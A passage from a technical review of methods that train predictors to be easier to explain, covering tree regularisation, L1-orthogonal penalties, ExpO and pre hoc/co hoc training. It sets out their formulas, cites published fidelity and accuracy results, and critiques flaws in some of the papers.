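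An intensive-care specialist who examined the trees found the one for ventilation sensible because it used measures of breathing. The tree for death in hospital assigned a high risk to some young patients without organ failure and a low risk to some with it. Wu and colleagues take this as a hint that the data lack relevant variables. But fidelity was lowest for this outcome, at 0.81, so the odd rule could have come from the tree rather than the network.

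A lender can at least check whether the tree and the network agree about a particular applicant. If they disagree, the tree's path can't explain the refusal.

### Comparison with a tree distilled afterwards

*Beyond Sparsity* gives no fidelity figures for trees distilled from unpenalised networks, so it can't show how much fidelity the training added. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, supply this baseline. They also propose a simpler penalty:

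$$\Omega(W) = \lambda_1 \sum_l \lVert W_l \rVert_1 + \lambda_{\text{orth}} \sum_l \lVert W_l^\top W_l - I \rVert_1$$

$W_l$ contains the weights of layer $l$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The L1 term pushes most weights to zero, so each unit depends on few inputs and its boundary looks more like a tree's test of a single feature. The orthogonality term discourages units from all relying on the same features. Both terms depend only on the weights, so training requires neither a tree nor an estimator.

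Schaaf and colleagues measured fidelity as label agreement on test data, averaged over five runs:

| Dataset | No penalty | L1 | Tree penalty | L1-orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic parabola | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Iris flowers | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Breast cancer | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Pima diabetes | 0.86 | 0.87 | – | 0.90 |
| Titanic survival | 0.89 | 0.93 | – | 0.94 |
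| Mushrooms | 0.98 | 0.98 | – | 0.98 |
| Census income | 0.94 | 0.95 | – | 0.95 |
| Hospital readmission | 0.81 | – | – | 0.92 |

Tree regularisation raised fidelity by at most 0.02, about as much as scores varied between runs. On five of the eight datasets, Schaaf and colleagues could not get it to shorten the trees reliably, possibly because it has so many parameters to tune. L1-orthogonal regularisation raised fidelity substantially on the hospital readmission data and by smaller amounts on most other datasets. On the Titanic data, ordinary L1 regularisation accounted for 0.04 of the 0.05 gain.

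The penalties generally shortened the trees as well, so fidelity alone understates their benefit. Schaaf and colleagues chose the shortest trees whose networks still matched the unpenalised network's AUC. An ordinary network may therefore be easy enough to imitate with a large tree, and the main benefit of the penalties is that a smaller tree is enough.

### The trade between size, fidelity and accuracy

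For a fixed network, a smaller tree usually has lower fidelity. Training can shrink the tree and raise fidelity together by making the network itself simpler. On the census data, a stronger L1-orthogonal penalty simplified the network, cutting the average path length from 39 to 1.7 while fidelity rose from 0.95 to 1.00. In the extreme case, a tree with no tests perfectly imitates a network that gives everyone the same label.

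Tree regularisation therefore sacrifices accuracy rather than fidelity. On the mushroom data, one strongly penalised network was so simple that its tree tested only whether the mushroom was odourless, and the AUC was 0.88. Schaaf and colleagues considered a tree with a path length of 6.1 more informative.

On some tasks, tree regularisation cannot make a network both accurate and interpretable. On the speech data, it could shorten the average path only to about 30 before accuracy fell too far, and Wu and colleagues accept that such a tree is still not interpretable. They think a person could potentially simulate a tree with an average path of up to 10, but would find one beyond 20 extremely hard, if not impossible, to follow.

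### Stability and training time

A finished tree always gives the same output for the same input, but retraining the network can change the tree. With strong tree regularisation on the synthetic sequences, seven of ten training runs produced trees with identical structure, and the other three were similar. With weak regularisation, the trees varied widely. Schaaf and colleagues instead measured how often the trees from ten runs all gave the same label. On the census data, this agreement fell from 92% to 82% as the L1-orthogonal penalty grew stronger. Strong regularisation may have helped on the synthetic task because the data followed a simple rule that every run could recover.

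Wu and colleagues report that tree regularisation less than doubles training time. This holds for speech, where one pass through the data took 3,977 seconds instead of 2,117, but not for sepsis, where it took 2,015 seconds instead of 822. These times include retraining the estimator. Retraining it only every 25 passes reduces the average for speech to 2,191 seconds, which is 74 seconds more per pass than training without tree regularisation, or about four hours over the 200 passes used.

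If LIME took half a second per explanation and reading the tree took no computing time, tree regularisation would make up those four hours after about 30,000 explanations. It would never make them up against a distilled tree, which is just as fast to use. Tree regularisation is therefore worth the extra time over distillation only if it produces a better tree. It also took 30 to 73 times as long as L1-orthogonal regularisation on the three datasets where Schaaf and colleagues could compare them.

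### One tree for each region

A single tree may need many tests because different groups of cases follow different rules. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) therefore fits a separate tree to each part of the input space. People choose the regions in advance, for example by the severity of a patient's illness, and training penalises the region with the longest average path:

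$$\Omega_{\text{regional}}(W) = \max_r \Omega_r(W)$$

Suppose two regions have average path lengths of 2 and 6. If the penalty were their sum, cutting the easy region from 2 to 0, which means giving everyone there the same answer, would reduce it as much as cutting the hard one from 6 to 4. If the penalty is the maximum, training can reduce it only by simplifying the hard region, until both are equally simple. Wu and colleagues use a smooth approximation of the maximum, which can give weight to several complex regions at once.

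In the 2021 experiments, regional regularisation usually predicted better than the global version when the trees were small. The comparison somewhat favours the regional version, because it measured tree size by path length within regions, which only that version minimises. Understanding the whole network also requires reading several trees. For sepsis patients with severe organ failure, though, the ventilation tree needed only one test, of the patient's level of consciousness.

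Using regions did not clearly improve fidelity. Agreement averaged 0.90 on both the sepsis and HIV data, while the single trees in the earlier experiments averaged 0.89 and 0.90, though the networks and some of the outcomes differed.

### Making the tree or rule exact

Other methods try to produce an explanation that matches the predictor exactly. For random forests and boosted trees, this needs no retraining. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Vidal and Schiffer that turns such an ensemble into the smallest single tree with identical predictions. This tree has perfect fidelity, but it may still be too large to read.

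*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) changes neural network training so that the finished network corresponds to a logical formula. The formula matches the network exactly if every unit meets a certain condition, and otherwise approximates it with a measurable error.

Another option is to train a tree by gradient descent and use it as the predictor. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) adds a penalty that makes each test in the tree depend mainly on a few features. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) uses a "soft" tree, which sends each case partly down several branches. It predicted almost as well as a neural network, while an ordinary decision tree did worst. But the soft tree had more than 400 parameters and was hardly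 easier to read than the network.

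## ExpO: training a network so that LIME explains it better

ExpO (Explanation-based Optimization), a method by Plumb and colleagues, trains a network so that a linear model fits it well near each input. LIME then explains the trained network in the usual way. A network that a small decision tree can imitate may still be hard for LIME to explain, because a tree's output stays flat and then jumps, and LIME's linear surrogate fits a jump badly. In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, Plumb and colleagues therefore argue that making a network more like a tree would make LIME's explanations worse.

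Comparing LIME's explanations of networks trained with and without ExpO shows the effect of training more clearly than comparing self-explaining networks with LIME, because only the predictor changes.

### The penalty

For each input $x$ in a batch of training data, Plumb and colleagues calculate the penalty and use it in five steps:

1. Draw $m$ points near $x$ by adding Gaussian noise to its features.
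2. Run the network on each point.
3. Fit a linear model to the network's outputs by least squares.
4. Take the mean squared error of that fit as the penalty.
5. Add the penalty, times the regularisation weight $\gamma$, to the prediction error, and update the network by gradient descent.

$$R(f, x) = \min_{\beta}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(f(x'_j) - \beta^\top x'_j\bigr)^2$$

The linear model replaces LIME in the training loop, where LIME would be too slow. It weights all samples equally and can use every feature.

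Take the lender's predictor and an applicant with debts at 50% of income. The predicted risk is 0.20 with one missed payment, 0.56 with two and 0.60 with three. If those are the three sampled points, the best straight line (with a constant term) gives:

| Missed payments | Predictor | Line | Gap | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 | Pushes the output up |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.45 | +0.11 | Pushes the output down |
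| 3 | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.05 | Pushes the output up |

The penalty is the mean of the squared gaps, about 0.0057. Its gradient has to account for the fact that changing the network also changes the best line. This turns out to be simple. Write $\hat{y}$ for the list of outputs and $H$ for the matrix that turns them into the line's values, which depends only on where the samples are. Then

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\,\hat{y}^\top (I - H)\,\hat{y}, \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial \hat{y}_j} = \frac{2}{m}\bigl(\hat{y}_j - (H\hat{y})_j\bigr)$$

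The penalty therefore pushes each output towards the current line in proportion to its distance from that line. Changes in the line itself don't contribute to the gradient, because the line already minimises the error.

### Why this is not smoothing

A smoothing penalty discourages any rapid change in the output. ExpO discourages only the changes that a linear model can't reproduce. The difference is clear from two functions of a single feature, with samples drawn around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5:

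| | $10x$ | $0.1\sin(20x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant (steepest slope) | 10 | 2 |
| Mean squared change in output | 25 | 0.005 |
| ExpO penalty | 0 | 0.005 |

A linear explanation fits the first function perfectly, so ExpO leaves it unchanged, whereas smoothing would mostly flatten it. ExpO removes the ripples from the second function.

The second function also shows why Plumb and colleagues fit a line to samples instead of using the network's gradient, which the penalty for self-explaining networks uses. At zero, the gradient is 2, which suggests that the output climbs steeply. But the output shows little overall trend across the neighbourhood, so a line fitted to samples has a slope close to zero.

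Plumb and colleagues do use smoothing for images, where changing one pixel has no clear meaning. This version, ExpO-Stability, penalises any change in the network's output near $x$. They tested it on MNIST with saliency maps, which rank pixels by the size of the network's gradient. It cut the maps' instability from 6.94 to 0.0008, and accuracy stayed at 99%. But smoothing also shrinks the gradients, so some of this improvement was automatic.

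### Cost

With $d$ features and $m$ samples, computing the penalty for one input takes $O(d^3 + d^2 m)$ operations plus $m$ predictor queries, and training repeats this for every input in every batch. The number of samples must exceed $d$, because otherwise the linear model can pass through every point and the penalty is zero. The number of operations therefore grows at least with the cube of $d$. One reviewer of Plumb and colleagues' paper considered this a severe limitation, since the models that most need explaining often have many features.

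ExpO-1D, a version that needs less computation, picks one feature at random, varies only that feature and penalises the error of a straight line fitted along it, as in the missed-payments example. This takes $O(m)$ operations however many features there are, and $m$ can be smaller than in the full version. But ExpO-1D can't detect some interactions. The function $x_1 x_2$ is a straight line in each feature when the other is fixed, so the penalty is zero everywhere, although no linear model of both features fits the function exactly.

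Plumb and colleagues' networks each trained within a few minutes on a desktop processor, and ExpO-1D halved the time per training step on their largest dataset. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (2024) gives independent timings on a graphics processor. Training a neural network on census data took 1,580 seconds with the full penalty and 686 with ExpO-1D. On the smaller COMPAS dataset, the times were 125 and 128 seconds. The penalty proposed in that paper, which has a different aim, took 82 seconds on the census data and 16 on COMPAS.

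ExpO adds this training time without making explanations faster, because LIME still has to run in full for each one. The extra time is worthwhile only if the explanations are better.

### Results with the same explainers

Plumb and colleagues tested ExpO on seven regression datasets and one dataset of hospital deaths. For each dataset, they chose the width and depth of an ordinary network by its validation error, then trained the same design with ExpO. They also chose ExpO's regularisation weight by validation error, so they did not select for good explanations. But trying six weights gave ExpO more chances to find an accurate network.

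They explained both networks with LIME and with MAPLE, a method that learns from the data which inputs count as neighbours. The table shows averages over 20 trials for six of the regression datasets, with the ordinary network first and the ExpO network second. The figures are squared errors or squared changes, so lower is better. MSD is a large dataset for predicting a song's release year, and MAPLE was too slow to test on it.

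| Dataset (features) | Prediction error | LIME neighbourhood error | LIME instability | MAPLE neighbourhood error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car fuel use (7) | 0.14 → 0.13 | 0.041 → 0.011 | 0.0011 → 0.0001 | 0.018 → 0.0015 |
| Communities (102) | 0.49 → 0.46 | 0.110 → 0.079 | 0.022 → 0.005 | 0.31 → 0.24 |
| Housing (11) | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.140 → 0.057 | 0.0047 → 0.0012 | 0.066 → 0.033 |
| Music (69) | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.112 → 0.066 | 0.011 → 0.0023 | 0.18 → 0.14 |
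| Red wine (11) | 0.65 → 0.64 | 0.033 → 0.0025 | 0.0013 → 0.00007 | 0.013 → 0.0028 |
| MSD (90) | 0.583 → 0.557 | 0.117 → 0.029 | 0.0368 → 0.0017 | – |

LIME's error fell on every dataset, and the predictions stayed about as accurate or improved slightly. The seventh dataset is almost exactly linear, so all its errors were tiny. ExpO-1D usually helped less. On MSD, for instance, it reduced the error only to 0.0575.

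One reviewer objected that Plumb and colleagues had scored ExpO on the measures it optimises. The researchers replied that the scores come from test inputs not used in training, and that they had trained only for fidelity, so the gain in stability was not guaranteed. The gains in fidelity and stability are related, though, because LIME's coefficients are less noisy when its surrogate fits better. The improvement with MAPLE is stronger evidence, because the penalty was not designed around MAPLE's neighbourhoods.

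An earlier version of the paper by Plumb and colleagues also contains a theoretical argument that the gains should carry over to new inputs. If the network's variance within any neighbourhood is at most $C$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the expected error of the linear fit exceeds its average over $n$ training inputs by no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^2 \log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which applies when the network is chosen independently of the $n$ inputs. But the network is trained to have a low penalty on those same inputs, so the test results are better evidence than the bound.

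### What the fidelity gain measures

Plumb and colleagues score neighbourhood fidelity with very small changes to the input, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose LIME's surrogate misses the prediction at $x$ by $a$, and its coefficients differ from the network's local slopes by $b$. If the network is close to linear over so small a region, the neighbourhood error is approximately

$$a^2 + 0.01\,\lVert b \rVert^2$$

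On the housing data, where most coefficients are below 0.5, getting one wrong by 0.3 would be a serious mistake in an explanation, but it would add only 0.0009 to the neighbourhood error. Most of that error comes from the first term, the error at the point itself. For the ordinary networks, LIME's point error was 0.14 on housing and 0.116 on MSD, almost the same as its neighbourhood error. The reported gain therefore mostly reflects LIME's surrogate coming closer to the prediction itself, and is weak evidence that the coefficients are more accurate.

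The regression results are unlikely to be explained by flatter outputs, although these also lower squared error. Shrinking all the outputs enough to reduce LIME's instability on MSD from 0.0368 to 0.0017 would mean dividing them by more than four, which would almost certainly have made the predictions worse.

The hospital data are less clear. Over ten trials, ExpO cut LIME's neighbourhood error from 0.182 to 0.051 for one of the network's two outputs. Accuracy was 83.4% with ExpO and 83.0% without it, a difference well within the uncertainty. But the error is measured on logits, which can all shrink without changing any predicted class, so similar accuracy doesn't rule out flattening.

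Plumb and colleagues also tested whether ordinary regularisation would have been enough, and found that it was not. On housing, LIME's neighbourhood error was 0.13 with an L1 penalty on the weights and 0.12 with an L2 penalty, compared with 0.057 for ExpO. On red wine, both penalties slightly increased the error. They helped much only on the nearly linear dataset. This differs from Schaaf and colleagues' results with decision trees, where L1 alone produced most of the gain on the Titanic data. Small weights do not necessarily make a network more linear near an input, so a penalty aimed directly at linearity appears to matter.

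### The explanation is of a different network

For the red-wine data, Plumb and colleagues print LIME's explanations of five predictions by each network. The ranges show how much retraining changed them:

| | Ordinary network | ExpO network |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for sulphates | 0.13 to 0.38 | 0.16 to 0.18 |
| Coefficient for alcohol | 0.24 to 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Coefficient for volatile acidity | −0.16 to −0.10 | −0.23 to −0.22 |
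| LIME neighbourhood error | 0.021 to 0.61 | 0.00007 to 0.008 |

Sulphates have the largest coefficient in the ordinary network's explanations for four of the five wines, while alcohol has the largest in the ExpO network's explanations for all five. The two networks predict wine quality about equally well, so we can't tell from the data which set of reasons is better. If a lender retrained its model this way, an applicant might get a different main reason for a refusal, and each reason could be true of the model it came from.

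The ExpO coefficients are also almost the same for all five wines, which suggests that the network has become nearly linear. An ordinary linear regression might then predict just as well, and it could be read without LIME. The table of main results has no such white-box baseline, so it doesn't show whether the network predicts better than one.

### Against a self-explaining network

Plumb and colleagues compared ExpO with the self-explaining network of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola on a breast-cancer dataset. When they tuned ExpO for accuracy, its network was significantly more accurate than the self-explaining one but harder for LIME to explain. They then deliberately made the penalty too strong, until the two networks were equally accurate:

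| Network and explainer | Neighbourhood error | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| ExpO tuned for accuracy, LIME | 0.1 | 0.0024 |
| ExpO over-regularised, LIME | 0.0035 | 0.000024 |
| Self-explaining network, LIME | 0.013 | 0.00075 |
| Self-explaining network, its own explanation | 0.000031 | 0.0021 |

At equal accuracy, LIME explained the ExpO network better than the self-explaining one on both measures. After a reviewer objected that nobody should use LIME on a network that already explains itself, Plumb and colleagues added the last row, which gives figures for the self-explaining network's own explanations. These had about a hundredth of the neighbourhood error of the over-regularised ExpO network's explanations but were nearly 90 times less stable, although Plumb and colleagues call the two sets of figures generally comparable.

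ExpO is more flexible because it works with any differentiable network and a developer can adjust the penalty to trade accuracy against explainability. But the comparison covers only one dataset. The earlier version of the paper also reports about 97% accuracy on MNIST for the self-explaining network, lower than the 98.7% to 99.11% its inventors reported, so how much accuracy that network loses may depend on who trains it.

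### Whether people can use the explanations

Fidelity scores barely change when an explanation's coefficients are wrong, but a person who acts on the explanation relies on those coefficients. Plumb and colleagues therefore recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to raise a predicted house price into a target range. At each step, participants could change one feature by a fixed amount. After every change, they saw a new explanation of how much each feature was expected to affect the price.

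Each participant completed five rounds with both networks, which were shown side by side in random order and started from the same house. The features had labels such as "Item 7" instead of their real names so that participants could not rely on what they knew about house prices.

Some rounds took hundreds of steps, probably because people were clicking at random. Plumb and colleagues removed anyone with a round in the top 1% for length, which left 54 participants. They took 11.45 steps on average with the ordinary network and 8.00 with the ExpO network, a reduction of 30% ($p = 0.001$). Their stated preferences pointed the same way:

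| | Ordinary network | ExpO network | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| More useful for the task | 11 | 28 | 15 |
| Better matched expectations | 11 | 26 | 17 |

Most people who preferred the ExpO network mentioned that prices changed the way the explanation led them to expect. Those who preferred the ordinary network mostly cared about finishing quickly. Some may have benefited from its errors, since an unexpected jump in price could land in the target range.

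The study used the same explainer for both networks, but the task itself also changed with the network. The ExpO network might have been easier to steer even without explanations. Plumb and colleagues also ran a simple program on the task, which gives each feature $i$ the score

$$s_i = -\lambda\,\Bigl|\,|c_i| - |y - t|\,\Bigr|$$

Here $c_i$ is the feature's coefficient, $y$ the current prediction and $t$ the target. The program chooses a feature with probability proportional to $e^{s_i}$, so it favours features whose expected effect is close to the change still needed. It too needed fewer steps with the ExpO network, and it had no prior knowledge and learned nothing between rounds. The most informative setting is $\lambda = 0$, where the program chooses at random and does not use the explanation, so any advantage for ExpO must come from the network. Plumb and colleagues do not discuss this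 case separately.

The study was not preregistered, as one reviewer noted, and it did not compare ExpO with other ways of improving explanations. It still provides better evidence than the fidelity scores do that ExpO makes LIME's coefficients more useful.

### Later tests

Two later papers reran versions of ExpO as a baseline, but neither reports LIME's fidelity. *Improving Decision Sparsity* instead counts how many features one has to change to a typical value to flip a decision. For a neural network on a credit dataset, the average was 2.70 with ordinary training and 2.67 with ExpO. The paper's own penalty, designed to lower this count, reduced it to 1.28. Making a network easier to approximate with a linear model therefore did little to shorten this kind of explanation.

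The ExpO networks were also less accurate than ordinary ones on six of the seven datasets, by 1 to 4 percentage points. At least part of this drop probably came from the ExpO networks' different training procedure. Networks trained under that procedure with the paper's own penalty lost 3 and 4 points on two of the datasets. Even so, ExpO may sometimes reduce accuracy.

*Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (Yoshikawa and Iwata, 2023) introduces ID-ExpO, a direct successor to ExpO that trains for a different kind of faithfulness. The insertion score measures how high the predicted probability rises as the most important features are added to a blank input. The deletion score measures how high the probability stays as those features are removed from the original input, so a low score is better. Both scores depend on the ranking of the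 features, which changes in jumps. ID-ExpO replaces the jumps with smooth transitions so that gradient descent can optimise the scores.

Yoshikawa and Iwata compared four ways of fine-tuning an image classifier, using 1,000 test images and Grad-CAM, an explainer based on the network's gradients. The table gives the share of images for which both scores improved or both became worse:

| Fine-tuning | Both better | Both worse |
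|---|---|---|
| ID-ExpO | 57.8% | 6.9% |
| ExpO-Stability | 41.9% | 6.7% |
| ExpO for fidelity | 38.7% | 7.7% |
| No explanation penalty | 34.6% | 11.1% |

ExpO for fidelity did only slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning. This comparison is not a fair test of its original purpose, because Plumb and colleagues did not consider fidelity suitable for images, and Grad-CAM does not fit a linear surrogate. But ID-ExpO also had the best insertion and deletion scores with LIME on all six tabular datasets that Yoshikawa and Iwata tried, so training for one measure of faithfulness evidently does not necessarily improve another.

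ID-ExpO's scores also call for some caution, because its penalty rewards the network for predicting correctly from a few features. The insertion score can therefore rise because the network predicts better when features are missing, even if the explanation ranks them no more accurately. ID-ExpO did improve a third measure that it was not trained to improve, which suggests that the gain extends beyond the two measures it targets. It still requires LIME's computation at prediction time and adds a large amount during training. With 200 altered copies of each of 128 images, one update requires 25,600 predictor queries.

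The most important comparison for ExpO is with a better explainer for the original network. Shrestha and colleagues cut root mean squared error by 47% on average through better sampling alone, which corresponds to a cut of roughly 72% in squared error. On the six regression datasets in the table above, ExpO cut LIME's squared neighbourhood error by 28% to 92%, or 62% on average. The datasets and neighbourhoods differ, so these figures can't establish which approach is better, but they make it plausible that a better sampler could match much of ExpO's fidelity gain.

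## Pre hoc and co hoc training: a white-box model that guides a black box

ExpO makes a network easier for LIME to explain, but LIME still has to fit a new surrogate for every prediction. Acun and Nasraoui, in *In-Training Explainability Frameworks* (2023), proposed fitting a single white-box model at training time and using it to explain every prediction. Training also penalises the black-box predictor when its outputs differ from the white box's. In pre hoc training, the developer fits the white box first and freezes it, whereas in co hoc training the developer trains both models together.

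### The two training procedures

In Acun and Nasraoui's experiments, the white box $g$ is a sparse logistic regression and the predictor $f$ is a factorization machine, a type of model common in recommender systems. A factorization machine converts the following score into a probability:

$$s(x) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_i \sum_{j>i} \langle v_i, v_j\rangle\, x_i x_j$$

The first two terms are the same as in a logistic regression. The last term adds an effect for every pair of features. Each feature $i$ has a short list of learned numbers, $v_i$, and the dot product of two features' lists sets the strength of their pair effect. These pair effects make the model hard to read. Setting them all to zero turns the factorization machine into a logistic regression, so the predictor can always match its white-box model.

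Pre hoc training has three steps:

1. Fit the white box to the true labels.
2. Freeze its coefficients.
3. Train the predictor on the same labels, with an added penalty for disagreeing with the white box.

Co hoc training starts with both models untrained. For each batch of data, it computes both models' outputs, combines their errors and their disagreement into one loss, and updates both models. With $\theta$ for the predictor's parameters and $\phi$ for the white box's coefficients, the two losses are

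$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\bigl(y_i, f(x_i)\bigr) + \lambda D(f,g) + \lambda_\theta \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{co}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Bigl[\ell\bigl(y_i, f(x_i)\bigr) + \ell\bigl(y_i, g(x_i)\bigr)\Bigr] + \lambda D(f,g) + \lambda_\theta \lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \lambda_\phi \lVert\phi\rVert^2$$

The prediction error $\ell$ is the binary cross-entropy, $-y\ln p - (1-y)\ln(1-p)$, which grows without limit as the probability a model assigns to the correct class approaches zero.

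| Term | What it penalises | Pre hoc | Co hoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell(y, f)$ | The predictor's errors | Yes | Yes |
| $\ell(y, g)$ | The white box's errors | Only in step 1 | Yes |
| $\lambda D(f,g)$ | Disagreement between the two models | Moves only the predictor | Moves both |
| $\lambda_\theta \lVert\theta\rVert^2$ | Large parameters in the predictor | Yes | Yes |
| $\lambda_\phi \lVert\phi\rVert^2$ | Large coefficients in the white box | No | Yes |

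Suppose an applicant defaulted, and the predictor had estimated the risk at 0.9 while the white box had estimated it at 0.6. The predictor's error term pushes its output up towards 1, while the disagreement term pulls it down towards 0.6. In co hoc training, the disagreement term also pulls the white box's output up towards 0.9.

Acun and Nasraoui intend the last term to make the white box sparse. But unlike the lasso penalty, a squared penalty does not set weak coefficients to zero, so this loss would not by itself produce a short explanation.

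### The published formula for disagreement

Acun and Nasraoui define $D$ as the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which builds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two predicted probabilities $p$ and $q$ of the same event:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

$$\text{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(p\,\Vert\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(q\,\Vert\,m), \qquad m = \frac{p+q}{2}$$

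For outputs of 0.9 and 0.6, the midpoint $m$ is 0.75, and the calculation is

$$\text{KL}(0.9\,\Vert\,0.75) = 0.9\ln 1.2 + 0.1\ln 0.4 \approx 0.072$$

$$\text{KL}(0.6\,\Vert\,0.75) = 0.6\ln 0.8 + 0.4\ln 1.6 \approx 0.054$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of the two, about 0.063 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It can never exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.693, which Acun and Nasraoui list among its advantages.

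When they write out the full loss, however, the midpoint disappears:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{y}_{g,i}\ln\frac{\hat{y}_{g,i}}{\hat{y}_{f,i}} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{y}_{f,i}\ln\frac{\hat{y}_{f,i}}{\hat{y}_{g,i}}\right)$$

This is a symmetrised Kullback-Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit. If $\hat{y}$ is the predicted probability of one outcome, as it is elsewhere in the same loss, the formula also leaves out the other outcome. The differences can be large:

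| Outputs of the two models | Jensen-Shannon | Symmetrised Kullback-Leibler | Formula as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.063 | 0.269 | 0.061 |
| 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.063 | 0.269 | 0.208 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.637 | 4.503 | 2.252 |

The first two rows describe the same disagreement, once as the probability of default and once as the probability of repayment. The printed formula penalises it more than three times as heavily in the second case.

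For small gaps, the symmetrised Kullback-Leibler divergence is about four times the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so swapping them mostly rescales $\lambda$. For large gaps, the symmetrised Kullback-Leibler divergence gives a much larger penalty. The printed formula also sums the disagreement over a batch but averages the prediction errors. Implemented as printed, it would multiply the weight on fidelity by the batch size, which was 64 on two of the datasets and 2,056 on the third.

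The experiments may well have used the correct divergence, but anyone who implemented the loss as printed would train a different predictor. The error persists in a follow-up, *Optimizing Local Explainability in Robotic Grasp Failure Prediction* (2025), which defines the Jensen-Shannon divergence correctly but then prints the formula without the midpoint.

### Global fidelity and accuracy

Acun and Nasraoui tested both procedures on three datasets. MovieLens 100k and MovieLens 1M contain about 100,000 and 1 million film ratings, and the task is to predict whether a user gave a film at least three stars. HELOC contains 10,459 applications for home-equity credit lines, and the task is to predict whether the applicant will repay on time. They measured both accuracy and global fidelity by AUC on held-out data:

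| | MovieLens 100k: AUC | Fidelity | MovieLens 1M: AUC | Fidelity | HELOC: AUC | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White box alone | 0.7655 | – | 0.7882 | – | 0.7616 | – |
| Ordinary black box | 0.7784 | 0.8287 | 0.8078 | 0.8875 | 0.7703 | 0.7728 |
| Pre hoc | 0.7801 | 0.9094 | 0.8033 | 0.9404 | 0.7698 | 0.8454 |
| Co hoc | 0.7816 | 0.9194 | 0.8036 | 0.9484 | 0.7743 | 0.8572 |

Co hoc training raised fidelity by 0.06 to 0.09, while the predictor's AUC changed by no more than 0.0042. Flatter outputs can't explain the gain, because flattening doesn't affect AUC.

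The ordinary black box's fidelity score comes from a white box trained on the true labels, without using the predictor's outputs. Acun and Nasraoui describe this score as post-hoc explainability "without any optimization". A real post-hoc surrogate would be a logistic regression fitted to the predictor's outputs, and it would probably score higher. The table shows that the penalty brings the two models closer together, but not that it works better than fitting a surrogate afterwards.

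A factorization machine's single-feature weights $w_i$ are as readable as the white box's coefficients, so comparing the two could also partly show whether the models rely on the same features. Acun and Nasraoui do not make this comparison.

### What a stronger penalty costs

The predictor's AUC seems to change very little, but the black box was only slightly more accurate than the white box to begin with. On MovieLens 1M its lead was 0.0196. The next table shows how much of that lead remained after pre hoc training with different regularisation weights:

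| $\lambda$ | Predictor's AUC | Share of the lead kept | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8079 | 100% | 0.8871 |
| 0.25 | 0.8076 | 99% | 0.9058 |
| 0.5 | 0.8033 | 77% | 0.9404 |
| 0.75 | 0.7954 | 37% | 0.9696 |
| 1 | 0.7896 | 7% | 0.9856 |

Up to a weight of 0.25, fidelity rose with almost no loss of accuracy. At a weight of 1, the white box explained the predictor almost perfectly, but the predictor was hardly more accurate than the white box. Co hoc training preserved slightly more of the predictor's lead over the white box at that weight, with an AUC of 0.7924. Acun and Nasraoui used validation data to choose a weight of 0.5 for this dataset. Accuracy was best at 0.1 and fidelity at 1, so the choice reflects a judgement about how much accuracy to give up for fidelity.

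On HELOC, a stronger penalty improved accuracy as well as fidelity. Raising the weight from 0.01 to 1 increased the co hoc predictor's AUC from 0.7591 to 0.7743, probably by reducing overfitting, since the lightly penalised predictor was less accurate than the white box. But a weight of 0.01 should barely affect training, so that predictor should have roughly matched the ordinary black box, which had an AUC of 0.7703 in the main results. The difference of 0.011 suggests that the ordinary model was trained differently or that results vary considerably between runs. Either way, co hoc training's apparent gain of 0.004 over the ordinary black box is too small to attribute to the penalty.

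Co hoc training had higher fidelity than pre hoc training in 16 of the 18 combinations of dataset and weight, with one tie, but the difference was usually about 0.01 or less. That is a small gain for training both models together, especially if a lender already has a trusted scorecard that could serve as the frozen white box. Acun and Nasraoui suggest that other differentiable white boxes, such as sparse additive models, could replace the logistic regression. Only co hoc training needs a differentiable white box. Pre hoc training treats the white box's outputs as fixed numbers, so an ordinary decision tree would also work.

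### Compared with a surrogate fitted afterwards

A similar method has been tested against the missing baseline. Charalampakos and Koutsopoulos (2023), in *Exploring Multi-Task Learning for Explainability*, trained a neural network and a linear model together with the loss

$$\alpha\,\ell\bigl(y, f(x)\bigr) + (1-\alpha)\bigl(g(x) - f(x)\bigr)^2$$

Here a smaller $\alpha$ means a stronger fidelity penalty. Unlike in co hoc training, the linear model has no error term of its own, so it learns only to imitate the network. For comparison, Charalampakos and Koutsopoulos trained a network normally and then fitted a linear surrogate to its outputs.

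The main figures in the table show how well each model predicts. They are squared errors for the first three datasets, where lower is better, and accuracies for the last two, where higher is better. The figures in brackets are fidelity errors, the mean squared difference between the network and its linear explainer.

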